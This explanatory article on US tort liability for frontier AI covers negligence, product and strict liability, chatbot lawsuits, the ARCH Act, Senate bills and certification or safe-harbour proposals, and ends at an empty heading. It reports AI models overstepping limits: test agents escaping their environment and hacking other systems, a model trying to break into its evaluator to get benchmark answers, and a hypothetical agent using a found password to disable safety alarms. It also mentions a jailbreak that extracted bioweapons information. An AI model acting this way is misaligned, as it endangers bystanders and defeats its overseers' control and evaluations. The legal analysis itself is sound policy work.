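# Strict liability for high-risk AI development and safety verification before deployment

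## Liability rules and what an AI developer can be sued for today

Strict liability for high-risk AI development is a proposed legal rule that would make a company pay for the harm caused by a sufficiently dangerous AI system it built, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Safety verification before deployment is a check, by someone other than the developer, that the developer follows its own safety rules and that those rules work. Some writers on AI policy want strict liability alone, and some would let a developer escape it by proving its system safe. Others would keep the ordinary liability rules and add compulsory oversight, or would protect companies from lawsuits if they obtain a certificate. All of these proposals would change existing law, which in the United States is mostly tort law.

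### How a tort claim works

Tort law lets an injured person, the claimant (or "plaintiff" in American courts), sue whoever caused the injury, the defendant. The claimant has to show that she suffered a kind of harm the law recognises, such as a broken leg or a burnt house, and that the defendant caused it. To prove causation, she has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the link between the two is not too remote. A successful claimant receives damages, a sum that should put her, as far as money can, where she would have been without the injury.

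Judges made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version, which its legislature can change. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of it called Restatements. These are not binding, but courts often treat them almost as statutes, according to the Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*.

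Liability rules differ mainly in what the claimant must prove about the defendant's behaviour. In a hypothetical case, a company rents out an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and a cold-storage warehouse uses it to cut its electricity bill. One night the agent finds a password in a maintenance file, uses it to enter the refrigeration controls, and switches off an alarm and a ventilation fan to save power. Ammonia leaks into the building next door and injures a baker working there, who spends three weeks in hospital and has losses of $400,000. She never bought the agent and had never heard of the company that made it.

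Under negligence, the baker must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the developer had tested whether its agents use passwords nobody gave them, hired outside testers, fixed everything they found, and never seen this behaviour, she probably loses. She then bears the $400,000 herself unless the warehouse owes her something. If instead the developer's engineers had watched agents take passwords in trials, and the company released the product anyway to meet a launch date, she probably wins. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a court will usually count a breach of industry safety standards strongly against a defendant. Compliance with official regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability, but not sufficient.

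Products liability covers makers and sellers of defective products, and both buyers and bystanders can use it. It developed because injured customers had trouble proving carelessness. In 1944 Roger Traynor, a California judge, pointed out that a customer can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does, and over the following decades courts stopped requiring that proof. But only part of the modern doctrine is strict. If a bottle leaves the factory with a crack that isn't part of its design, the maker is liable however careful the factory was. If the complaint is about the design itself, under the 1998 Restatement courts weigh risk against utility, which comes close to asking whether the designer was reasonable. Some states, including California, also let a claimant argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker may also be liable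 for failing to warn.

The baker would argue that any design that lets an agent touch safety alarms is defective, and that a hard block would have cost little. This is a good argument if the court accepts that the agent is a product. But a program that runs on the developer's servers and that customers rent by the month could equally be a service, and then the special rules for products would not apply.

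Under full strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove only harm and causation. The tests, the outside experts and the repaired faults do not affect whether the developer owes the baker her $400,000. Little changes for a reckless developer, which would probably have been liable for negligence anyway, though the baker no longer has to pay to find proof of negligence in its engineering records. The main change is for a careful developer, which pays under strict liability but not under negligence. Most of the dispute over AI liability is about whether careful developers should have to pay.

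The warehouse may share the blame because it left a password unsecured. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer and 30% to the warehouse. Under joint and several liability, the baker can collect the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can then seek the other's share. If the warehouse is bankrupt, the developer bears the missing $120,000. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the baker bears that loss. Many states have limited joint and several liability, so the outcome depends on where she sues. The rule matters for AI because separate companies often adapt, host and deploy a developer's model before it reaches the victim. Joint and several liability also gives claimants a reason to sue the richest defendant in that chain, a practice that Hyperdimensional's essay counts among the failures of American tort law.

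### When an activity counts as abnormally dangerous

Courts impose strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, also called ultrahazardous, and are slow to add to it. The list includes keeping wild animals, storing explosives in populated areas, and blasting. Blasting is the textbook case because, as Porcaro (2026) explains in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, tunnels and mines need dynamite, but some debris may land where nobody expected it, however careful the crew.

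Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out six factors for a judge to weigh:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on;
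- whether its dangerous attributes outweigh its value to the community.

Blasting in a city scores high on nearly all of these factors. Flying rock can kill people, and even a careful crew can't predict exactly how the rock will break. Few people do blasting, and a residential street is a poor place for it. Only the last factor favors the defendant, because the community wants the tunnel being built, but courts still impose strict liability. No single factor is decisive, and a court might rule differently if the same charge were set off in an empty desert.

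Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaces the weighing of factors with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. Value to the community is no longer a separate factor. Under the older test, an AI developer could point to the medicines its models help to find, but that argument has no obvious place in the newer one. However, because the first requirement assumes reasonable care by everyone involved, an activity that careful customers could make safe does not meet it. A developer could argue that this excludes a model that is dangerous mainly when criminals use it.

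Even for an activity on the list, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that got the activity listed. In *Foster v. Preston Mill*, a 1954 Washington case, vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their kittens. The farmer could not recover under strict liability, because frightened mink are not the reason the law treats blasting as dangerous. A second limit matters more for AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's control. A company that sells dynamite, for example, is generally not strictly liable when the buyer sets it off, although the buyer is.

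### Where in a model's life harm can arise

Whether an AI developer looks more like the blaster or the dynamite seller depends on when the harm occurs. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan describes a model as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs and is made up of a vast array of numbers called weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, then trains it further to strengthen it and tests what it can do.

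An AI system can cause harm before it is sold. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing and had not put on sale escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Porcaro's account, OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. A public-interest law nonprofit sued over the attack in September, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, and California sued in November.

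The next stage is internal use, when a company uses a model for its own code and research, sometimes before any outsider has access. The developer then releases the model in one of two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which allows it to watch for misuse and withdraw the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Other firms and individuals can then retrain the model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and the original developer may not know. Thieves could do the same with stolen weights.

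The choice of rule therefore decides which of these stages the law covers. Products liability applies to products that are commercially sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover harm from internal use, stolen weights, or many models whose weights are free to download. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities seems to fit best when the developer itself runs the dangerous model, in training, testing and internal use, and less well once others have the weights. Negligence applies at every stage, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their conduct foreseeably puts at risk.

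### Rules before harm and lawsuits after it

All three liability rules apply only after somebody gets hurt. Under a licensing or certification scheme, the developer has to satisfy a regulator or an independent examiner before it trains or releases a model, and can face a penalty for skipping a required test even if no accident follows.

Lawyers call regulation an *ex ante* approach and tort law an *ex post* one, and van der Merwe and colleagues see some real advantages in tort law. A court rules after an accident has happened, so no official has to predict how a new technology will fail. Judges spread over fifty states are also harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But a final judgment can take years, and most claims settle first, which leaves little precedent for later cases. Some victims never sue, because a person whose bank password has been stolen, for example, may never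 learn that an AI model was involved. Harms such as election interference have no obvious claimant. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and tort law, but would choose regulation if forced to pick one.

### What the law is in December 2026

The United States has little regulation of frontier models, so for now lawsuits are the main legal check on their developers. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

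Negligence law has gaps even when the developer was plainly careless. The general duty of care protects people's bodies and property, and extends to purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Had the agent in the warehouse defrauded the baker of her savings instead of poisoning her, existing negligence doctrine might well have given her nothing. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black hole" and wants courts to close it. However, a 2025 California statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so a developer sued there cannot blame the agent's own decision.

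Whether software is a product remains unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that the usual answer was no, except where the software formed part of a physical product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first case in which a court considered the question for a chatbot, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the core allegation was that "personalized" content from the chatbot contributed to his decision. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The ruling came from a trial court at an early stage, when the judge assumes that the claimant's facts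 are true. No appeal court will review it, because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, including about methods of self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence on the same two grounds. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a theory set out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI answered that Adam had misused the product and that its liability was limited, as Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve such cases, including *Raine*, be coordinated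 as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). As of early December, there is no known ruling in these cases on whether ChatGPT is a product.

According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a newer suit, which concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, filed three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general brought their own actions the same week, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

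Lawsuits over shootings concern a different part of negligence, the duty to protect strangers from a user. Families from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia say that ChatGPT had flagged a potential threat and that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities (*OpenAI sued over alleged failure to prevent mass shooting*, Daily Journal, 2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, Law360).

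A suit can seek a court order instead of damages. Four nonprofits sued five frontier developers in November 2026, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks such an order, as its title indicates.

Two states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require developers to report incidents and to explain in a written safety framework how they manage serious risks. Neither law seems to have changed who pays for an injury, since Ramakrishnan discusses both and still finds only negligence clearly applicable. But they could affect lawsuits indirectly, because claimants can measure a developer's conduct against its published safety rules, and courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as strong evidence of negligence.

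No court is known to have classified AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that it was only a matter of time before someone asked a court to do so, and in November Desai's *'Strict liability'* still presented the rule as a proposal. Porcaro favours strict liability but concedes that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because the doctrine developed around injuries and property damage, while the AI incidents of 2026 have mostly involved intrusion into computers and data. A legislature could also enact the rule. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that in October a bipartisan group of senators proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

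## The case for strict liability for the most dangerous AI

Supporters of strict liability for frontier AI want either a court or a legislature to adopt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for the rule since at least 2024, and returned to it in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. His *Your AI Breaks It?* begins with a neighbour whose blasting throws rubble onto you, or whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions, and Weil thinks a company developing frontier AI is in much the same position. Henson (2024), in *‘I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds’*, also applies the law of abnormally dangerous activities to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has gone furthest towards legislation by publishing a model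 bill in July 2026. It gives its reasons in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

### The arguments for the rule

The main argument for strict liability is that a serious risk remains even after a developer has taken reasonable care, and negligence law leaves third parties to bear it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's new model still has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, an average loss of $10 million a year. The developer pays none of that loss under negligence but all of it under strict liability, if it has the money, so strict liability also gives it a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

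Porcaro gives a technical reason to expect a large remaining risk. He expects a language model's guardrails to be imperfect because the model is complex, accepts any text as input and doesn't always answer the same text in the same way, and because the field is changing quickly. OpenAI's breaches of July 2026, which he calls a perfect example, are a rather poor one, because by his own account OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, and a company that skips safeguards may simply be negligent. A better example, which he also mentions, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. It reported that a model tried to break into its evaluation system to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. If specialist testers run into this behaviour, ordinary care by a company may not rule it out. However, this was an attempt, and it is weak evidence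 of how often careful developers will cause real injuries.

Victims also have trouble proving fault when the developer holds the evidence. To win a negligence claim, the baker from the warehouse example would need the records of what the agent's developer tested, what its engineers saw and which repairs they put off. A court can order the company to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute overstates the problem when it calls this burden impossible. But the process is slow, and one injured person's lawyers could easily spend more on experts than her claim is worth. Porcaro points out that judges and juries would also have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was.

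Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but she still has to prove that its model caused the harm, which can be just as hard with AI. If she can't find out whose model it was, she won't be compensated under any liability rule. Hugging Face had already reported an attack to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it.

Supporters also think it fair that the people who profit from a risky activity should pay for its accidents. The developer earns revenue from its agent, while the baker is harmed by the ammonia and gains nothing. Porcaro argues that a developer that doesn't pay for the harm leaves society to bear the costs. The Future of Life Institute objects in particular to business contracts in which frontier developers disclaim responsibility and pass it to the smaller companies that build on their models. The fairness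 argument is weaker if AI gives the public large benefits that developers are never paid for, which is one of the main objections from people who prefer negligence.

The last argument is that the developer knows most about the risk and can do most to reduce it. It chose the training data, and it can inspect the weights and retrain the model, whereas a startup that rents access can do very little. A developer that pays for every accident has to work out which precautions to take, and it has better information for this than a regulator, which has to decide in advance what to require. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 interview, Weil counts liability law's ability to adapt to new technologies without new legislation as an advantage.

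A negligence rule can even discourage a company from looking for problems. If an engineer writes a memo about a hazard and the company does nothing, the memo becomes strong evidence for a claimant. Under strict liability, the memo doesn't affect whether the company pays for the injury, although it might still matter for punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. But the argument from knowledge works much better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack knows the most important facts, and the developer may know none of them.

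### The Restatement factors applied to frontier development

If no legislature imposes strict liability, supporters will have to persuade a judge that frontier AI development should be subject to it, as blasting is. Some of the six factors in the Restatement (Second) of Torts support that argument, and others weigh against it.

The likelihood and severity of harm are separate factors, but the Restatement's commentary accepts a fairly small likelihood when the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. Supporters have a strong case on severity. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. There is also some evidence about infrastructure. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 about a model that guided attackers into the control network of a water facility. The attack involved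 more than 2,800 attempts on its credentials, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

Likelihood is harder to establish. By late July 2026, OpenAI's agents were reported to have taken answers to a benchmark, data that Porcaro described at the time as "fairly benign". In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A judge would have to estimate the chance of something much worse from very few past incidents.

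Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk is probably the most disputed factor. If an investigation finds that an accident happened because the developer left out an obvious safeguard, the victim can more easily prove negligence. But the developer can then argue that careful companies can avoid such accidents, so the activity isn't abnormally dangerous. A victim who wants strict liability has to argue that the accident could have happened even to a careful developer. Many claimants will plead both theories, so their lawyers will need to keep the two arguments separate.

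Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how the court defines the activity. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Similarly, courts treat blasting tunnels as dangerous, which few people do, rather than driving through them, which most people do. Weil and the Institute have the stronger argument on this point because they would apply strict liability to development. Henson applies the doctrine to certain uses of AI, so she would have to show that each of those uses is uncommon.

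The factor about place fits AI badly, because a model on a server has no neighbours in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent might be the network it runs on. Testing a hacking agent on a sealed computer is a bit like setting off explosives in an empty desert, while testing it with internet access is more like setting them off in a street. On this view, the factor would count against some tests but not against frontier development in general. The remaining factor, value to the community, favours the developer.

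A judge applying this list could reasonably decide either way. Weil concedes that applying the doctrine to software development would extend it significantly, but he thinks this is consistent with the reasons behind it. He argues that if judges accept that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, they should treat training and deploying it as abnormally dangerous. A judge who doubts the premise can reject the conclusion without disagreeing with him about tort law. Ramakrishnan also disagrees with Weil about tort law, and defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers.

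### The ARCH Act

A legislature can skip the weighing and declare frontier development abnormally dangerous. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a draft of such a law, written for the Future of Life Institute with a blank for the state's name. The ARCH Act would make a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm that its model causes "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

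Harm is catastrophic if it reaches any one of four thresholds:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A hundred separate deaths in one year would therefore count, if the families could prove that the same company's chatbots caused them. The baker's $400,000 is far below the threshold. OpenAI's breaches of July 2026 would probably fall outside the Act too, unless a court decided that one of the targets was critical infrastructure. Because of the thresholds, a developer whose model kills 99 people owes nothing under the Act for those deaths, but a hundredth death makes it strictly liable for all of them.

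A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about twelve days at full speed. The bill applies this threshold to the company, although the Institute's summary describes it as a property of the model. The bill defines a frontier model by ability, as one that can handle at least two kinds of human cognitive work and is capable of causing a catastrophe.

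A company above the threshold is liable even for a small, cheap model if that model is dangerous enough, whereas a company that has never crossed it is exempt even if its model is equally dangerous. The threshold does protect startups. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) replied to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, who had argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would hurt smaller developers. But if training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models will come from companies that the Act doesn't cover.

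All the frontier developers whose work contributed to the harmful model, called the "chain of development", are jointly and severally liable. Suppose one frontier developer, company A, trains a model, and another, company B, retrains it. A small firm then builds the result into software for water utilities. The software fails, 600 people fall seriously ill, and the damages come to $2 billion. A jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to A and 40% to B. The victims can collect the whole $2 billion from either company, and if B is bankrupt, A has to cover B's $800 million as well as its own $1.2 billion.

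The small firm owes nothing under the Act. Tsalidis exempts companies that deploy, resell or host a model, as well as ordinary users, universities and the makers of tools and datasets, unless they are under common control with the developer. Victims can still sue them for negligence. The Act reverses the usual law of dynamite by making the seller strictly liable instead of the buyer. Porcaro sketches a different version, which might make the hosting provider and the user pay together. The exemption makes sense if the accident came from something inside the model that the small firm couldn't have found, but less so if the firm connected a general-purpose model to the chemical valves without a manual override, because it could then have prevented the accident most cheaply.

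The developer of a model whose weights anyone can download is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after release, including those caused by versions that other people have modified. The limit to foreseeable catastrophes may not protect developers much. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got past the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and obtained information about biological weapons. After a demonstration like that, a developer could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they believe help defenders and make AI more transparent. The ARCH Act doesn't ban them, but a company that gives its weights away may earn too little from them to pay a judgment.

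The Act also stops developers from shifting their liability to others by contract. Terms that require a customer to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act are void, and terms of service can't force victims into private arbitration. Victims have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury, or should have discovered it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but that limit doesn't apply if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

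The bill may extend strict liability further than the Institute wants. The Institute's summary says frontier development is ultrahazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm, but the bill declares development, training and release abnormally dangerous whether or not such harm occurs. It also preserves every other claim under state law, so the baker could argue that the declaration entitles her to ordinary common-law strict liability for her $400,000. The drafters could easily have ruled out this argument but did not, though a court might still reject it because the rest of the bill is plainly about catastrophes.

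The ARCH Act has no cap on damages and no safe harbour, so a developer that passed every independent test owes as much after a disaster as one that ran no tests. It also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, which is strange given that the Future of Life Institute itself warns of failures too large for any insurer to cover. If the damage exceeded the developer's assets, victims would win their case but collect only part of the money.

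Weil and Henson both try to deal with this problem. According to Harvard (2026), where Weil spoke in February, his framework includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) explains that he wants people to be able to sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Henson proposes an insurance umbrella modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that arranges compensation for nuclear accidents.

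The Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), might do more for the baker. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The baker would no longer have to argue about whether a rented program is a service, but she would still need to show that the agent was defective.

### How strict the bills in Congress are

The two Senate bills stay much closer to existing law. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September, covers AI systems of every size and has no threshold of harm. A claimant can win by showing that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave careless warnings, or broke an explicit promise about the product. She can also win by showing that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed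 it, in which case the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

The claimant must still prove a defect, so liability may not be very strict in practice. For claims about careless design, the bill normally requires her to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. It has no separate test for defects in strict liability claims. If courts apply the alternative-design test to those claims too, a developer that did everything reasonable will usually win, much as it would in negligence. The rule will be considerably stricter if courts instead judge defects by what an ordinary consumer would expect.

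Other parts of the bill would help victims whichever way courts decide. The definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so the developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that it never designed its agent to take passwords. In claims about careless design, a court may infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind, which makes hidden evidence less of an obstacle. Financial loss counts as harm, which would fill much of the gap that Ramakrishnan calls a black hole. A product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour.

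The bill also differs from the ARCH Act in how it treats deployers and foreign developers. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the victim can sue the deployer instead. A foreign developer must appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before it offers a system there. The ARCH Act has no such requirement, so it could be hard to use against a company like Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Two more senators added their names to the AI LEAD Act in March, but it was still in the Judiciary Committee as of June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*.

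By 1 October 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which may not clearly cover an attack that no human intended. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear-cut answer under existing rules. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies.

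According to 葉, the bill makes a developer liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. These are fault standards, and the developer standard is close to negligence, although it carries criminal as well as civil penalties. It is also easier to meet than the "reckless design" standard Hawley had discussed earlier, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If breaches like July's happened again, with few safeguards and an agent trained to hack, prosecutors would have a good case under this bill, while the ARCH Act would probably not apply.

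At the same hearing, Ohm urged lawmakers to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He may have found few allies. Roll Call describes even Hawley's fault-based plan as a break with much of his party and with the White House, and most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its purpose similarly. That purpose doesn't require strict liability. Congress could help someone like the baker by removing the need to prove fault, or it could give bystanders a clear right to sue for carelessness and change nothing else. Any bill that the current Congress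 hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

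## The case for strict liability unless safety has been proved

Under the ARCH Act, a developer gains nothing in court by proving its model safe before release. Some writers would make strict liability the default but exempt developers who prove their models safe. Those developers would still pay for harm they caused carelessly, as other companies do, but not for harm that happened despite reasonable care.

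### Scherer's certification agency

Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, proposed an early version in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. The agency couldn't ban any system, but companies that developed, sold or operated an uncertified one would be strictly liable, jointly and severally, for the harm it caused. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence.

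Scherer splits the work between agencies and courts because they are good at different things. A trial concentrates on one accident and the feature that caused it, and each side can hire an expert who will support almost any claim. This makes trials a poor way to judge whether a technology is safe overall, though they are a good way to find out what happened in a particular case. He therefore has specialists at an agency assess the technology's overall safety and leaves individual cases to judges and juries.

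The developer would begin by testing its system in a closed environment, under rules the agency writes. These rules might forbid networked computers, robots, or anything else that lets a test affect the outside world. Tests that follow the rules would be exempt from strict liability. If the agency had banned networked computers, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 would presumably not have been exempt.

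The developer then applies for a certificate and has to hand over the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment in which it tested the system, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency runs its own tests and compares the system with published standards, which might cover physical danger, the system's goals and human control. It can limit a certificate to certain settings or safety procedures and offer a faster route for new versions and new uses.

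The disclosure list is outdated because a frontier model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can read as an engineer reads code. The agency would therefore have to rely much more on testing than Scherer supposed.

A certificate covers only the version the agency examined. A maker loses its protection if it sells to a distributor without a licence that forbids modifications. If the parties to a lawsuit disagree about whether someone changed the system, the court holds a hearing before trial to find the point where it departed from the certified version. Companies responsible for the system up to that point are liable only for negligence, and those responsible afterwards are strictly liable.

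The claims open to the baker injured by the ammonia leak would depend largely on whether the agent was certified. If it was uncertified, she could collect her $400,000 from either the developer or the warehouse, because Scherer's proposal makes operators liable too. If it was certified but the warehouse had altered it, she could hold the warehouse strictly liable but would need to prove that the developer was careless. If she won a case over a certified agent and every company involved was insolvent, she could claim the shortfall from a fund run by the agency.

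Scherer uses the term "differential tort liability" for a certification system with strict liability for uncertified AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) still lists this approach among current proposals.

### Aguirre's safe harbours

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, goes further. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should stop companies from building artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He takes the letters to stand for autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine all three at a high level, and he proposes liability as one of several tools for steering companies away from them.

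The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* propose a statute that would declare it abnormally dangerous to create or operate an advanced AI system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Companies that create, provide or host such a model would be strictly, jointly and severally liable for any harm it does, but its end users would not. The statute would have no threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an injury to one person would count.

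Aguirre then lists the safe harbours. Liability returns to the ordinary fault standard if the system is any one of the following:

- small, meaning that the computation used to train and run it stays below a threshold;
- weak, or roughly below a human expert at the tasks it is intended for;
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks;
- passive, meaning that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement;
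- safe, secure and controllable, either because the developer can prove it or because a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

For the first of these, the developer only has to supply credible estimates. The threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps Aguirre wants on all AI, which are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. To count as small, a system could therefore use at most 10^26 operations in training, the figure the ARCH Act also uses. If a developer trains a compact model on the output of a huge one, Aguirre would count the huge model's training towards the total, so the developer couldn't use this method to stay under the threshold.

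To use any of the other harbours, the developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In this scheme, the developer may also argue that the system is too weak, narrow or passive to belong in the strict category. An agency, or an auditor it accredits, decides whether to approve the safety case.

Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and to end in fines that mean little to companies of this size. A declaration that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026 also calls for criminal penalties for some executives. The ARCH Act might go further in one respect, because Tsalidis's definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through day-to-day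 authority over training or release. A hands-on chief executive could perhaps owe damages without having been careless.

The statute would also specify when a judge may order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. Such orders are the only part of the liability regime that could prevent a disaster directly, since damages prevent harm only by deterring developers.

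Alongside liability, Aguirre proposes five regulatory tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
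| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

His examples from the lower tiers include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is strong only in intelligence. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is strong only in generality.

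### Two systems under the scheme

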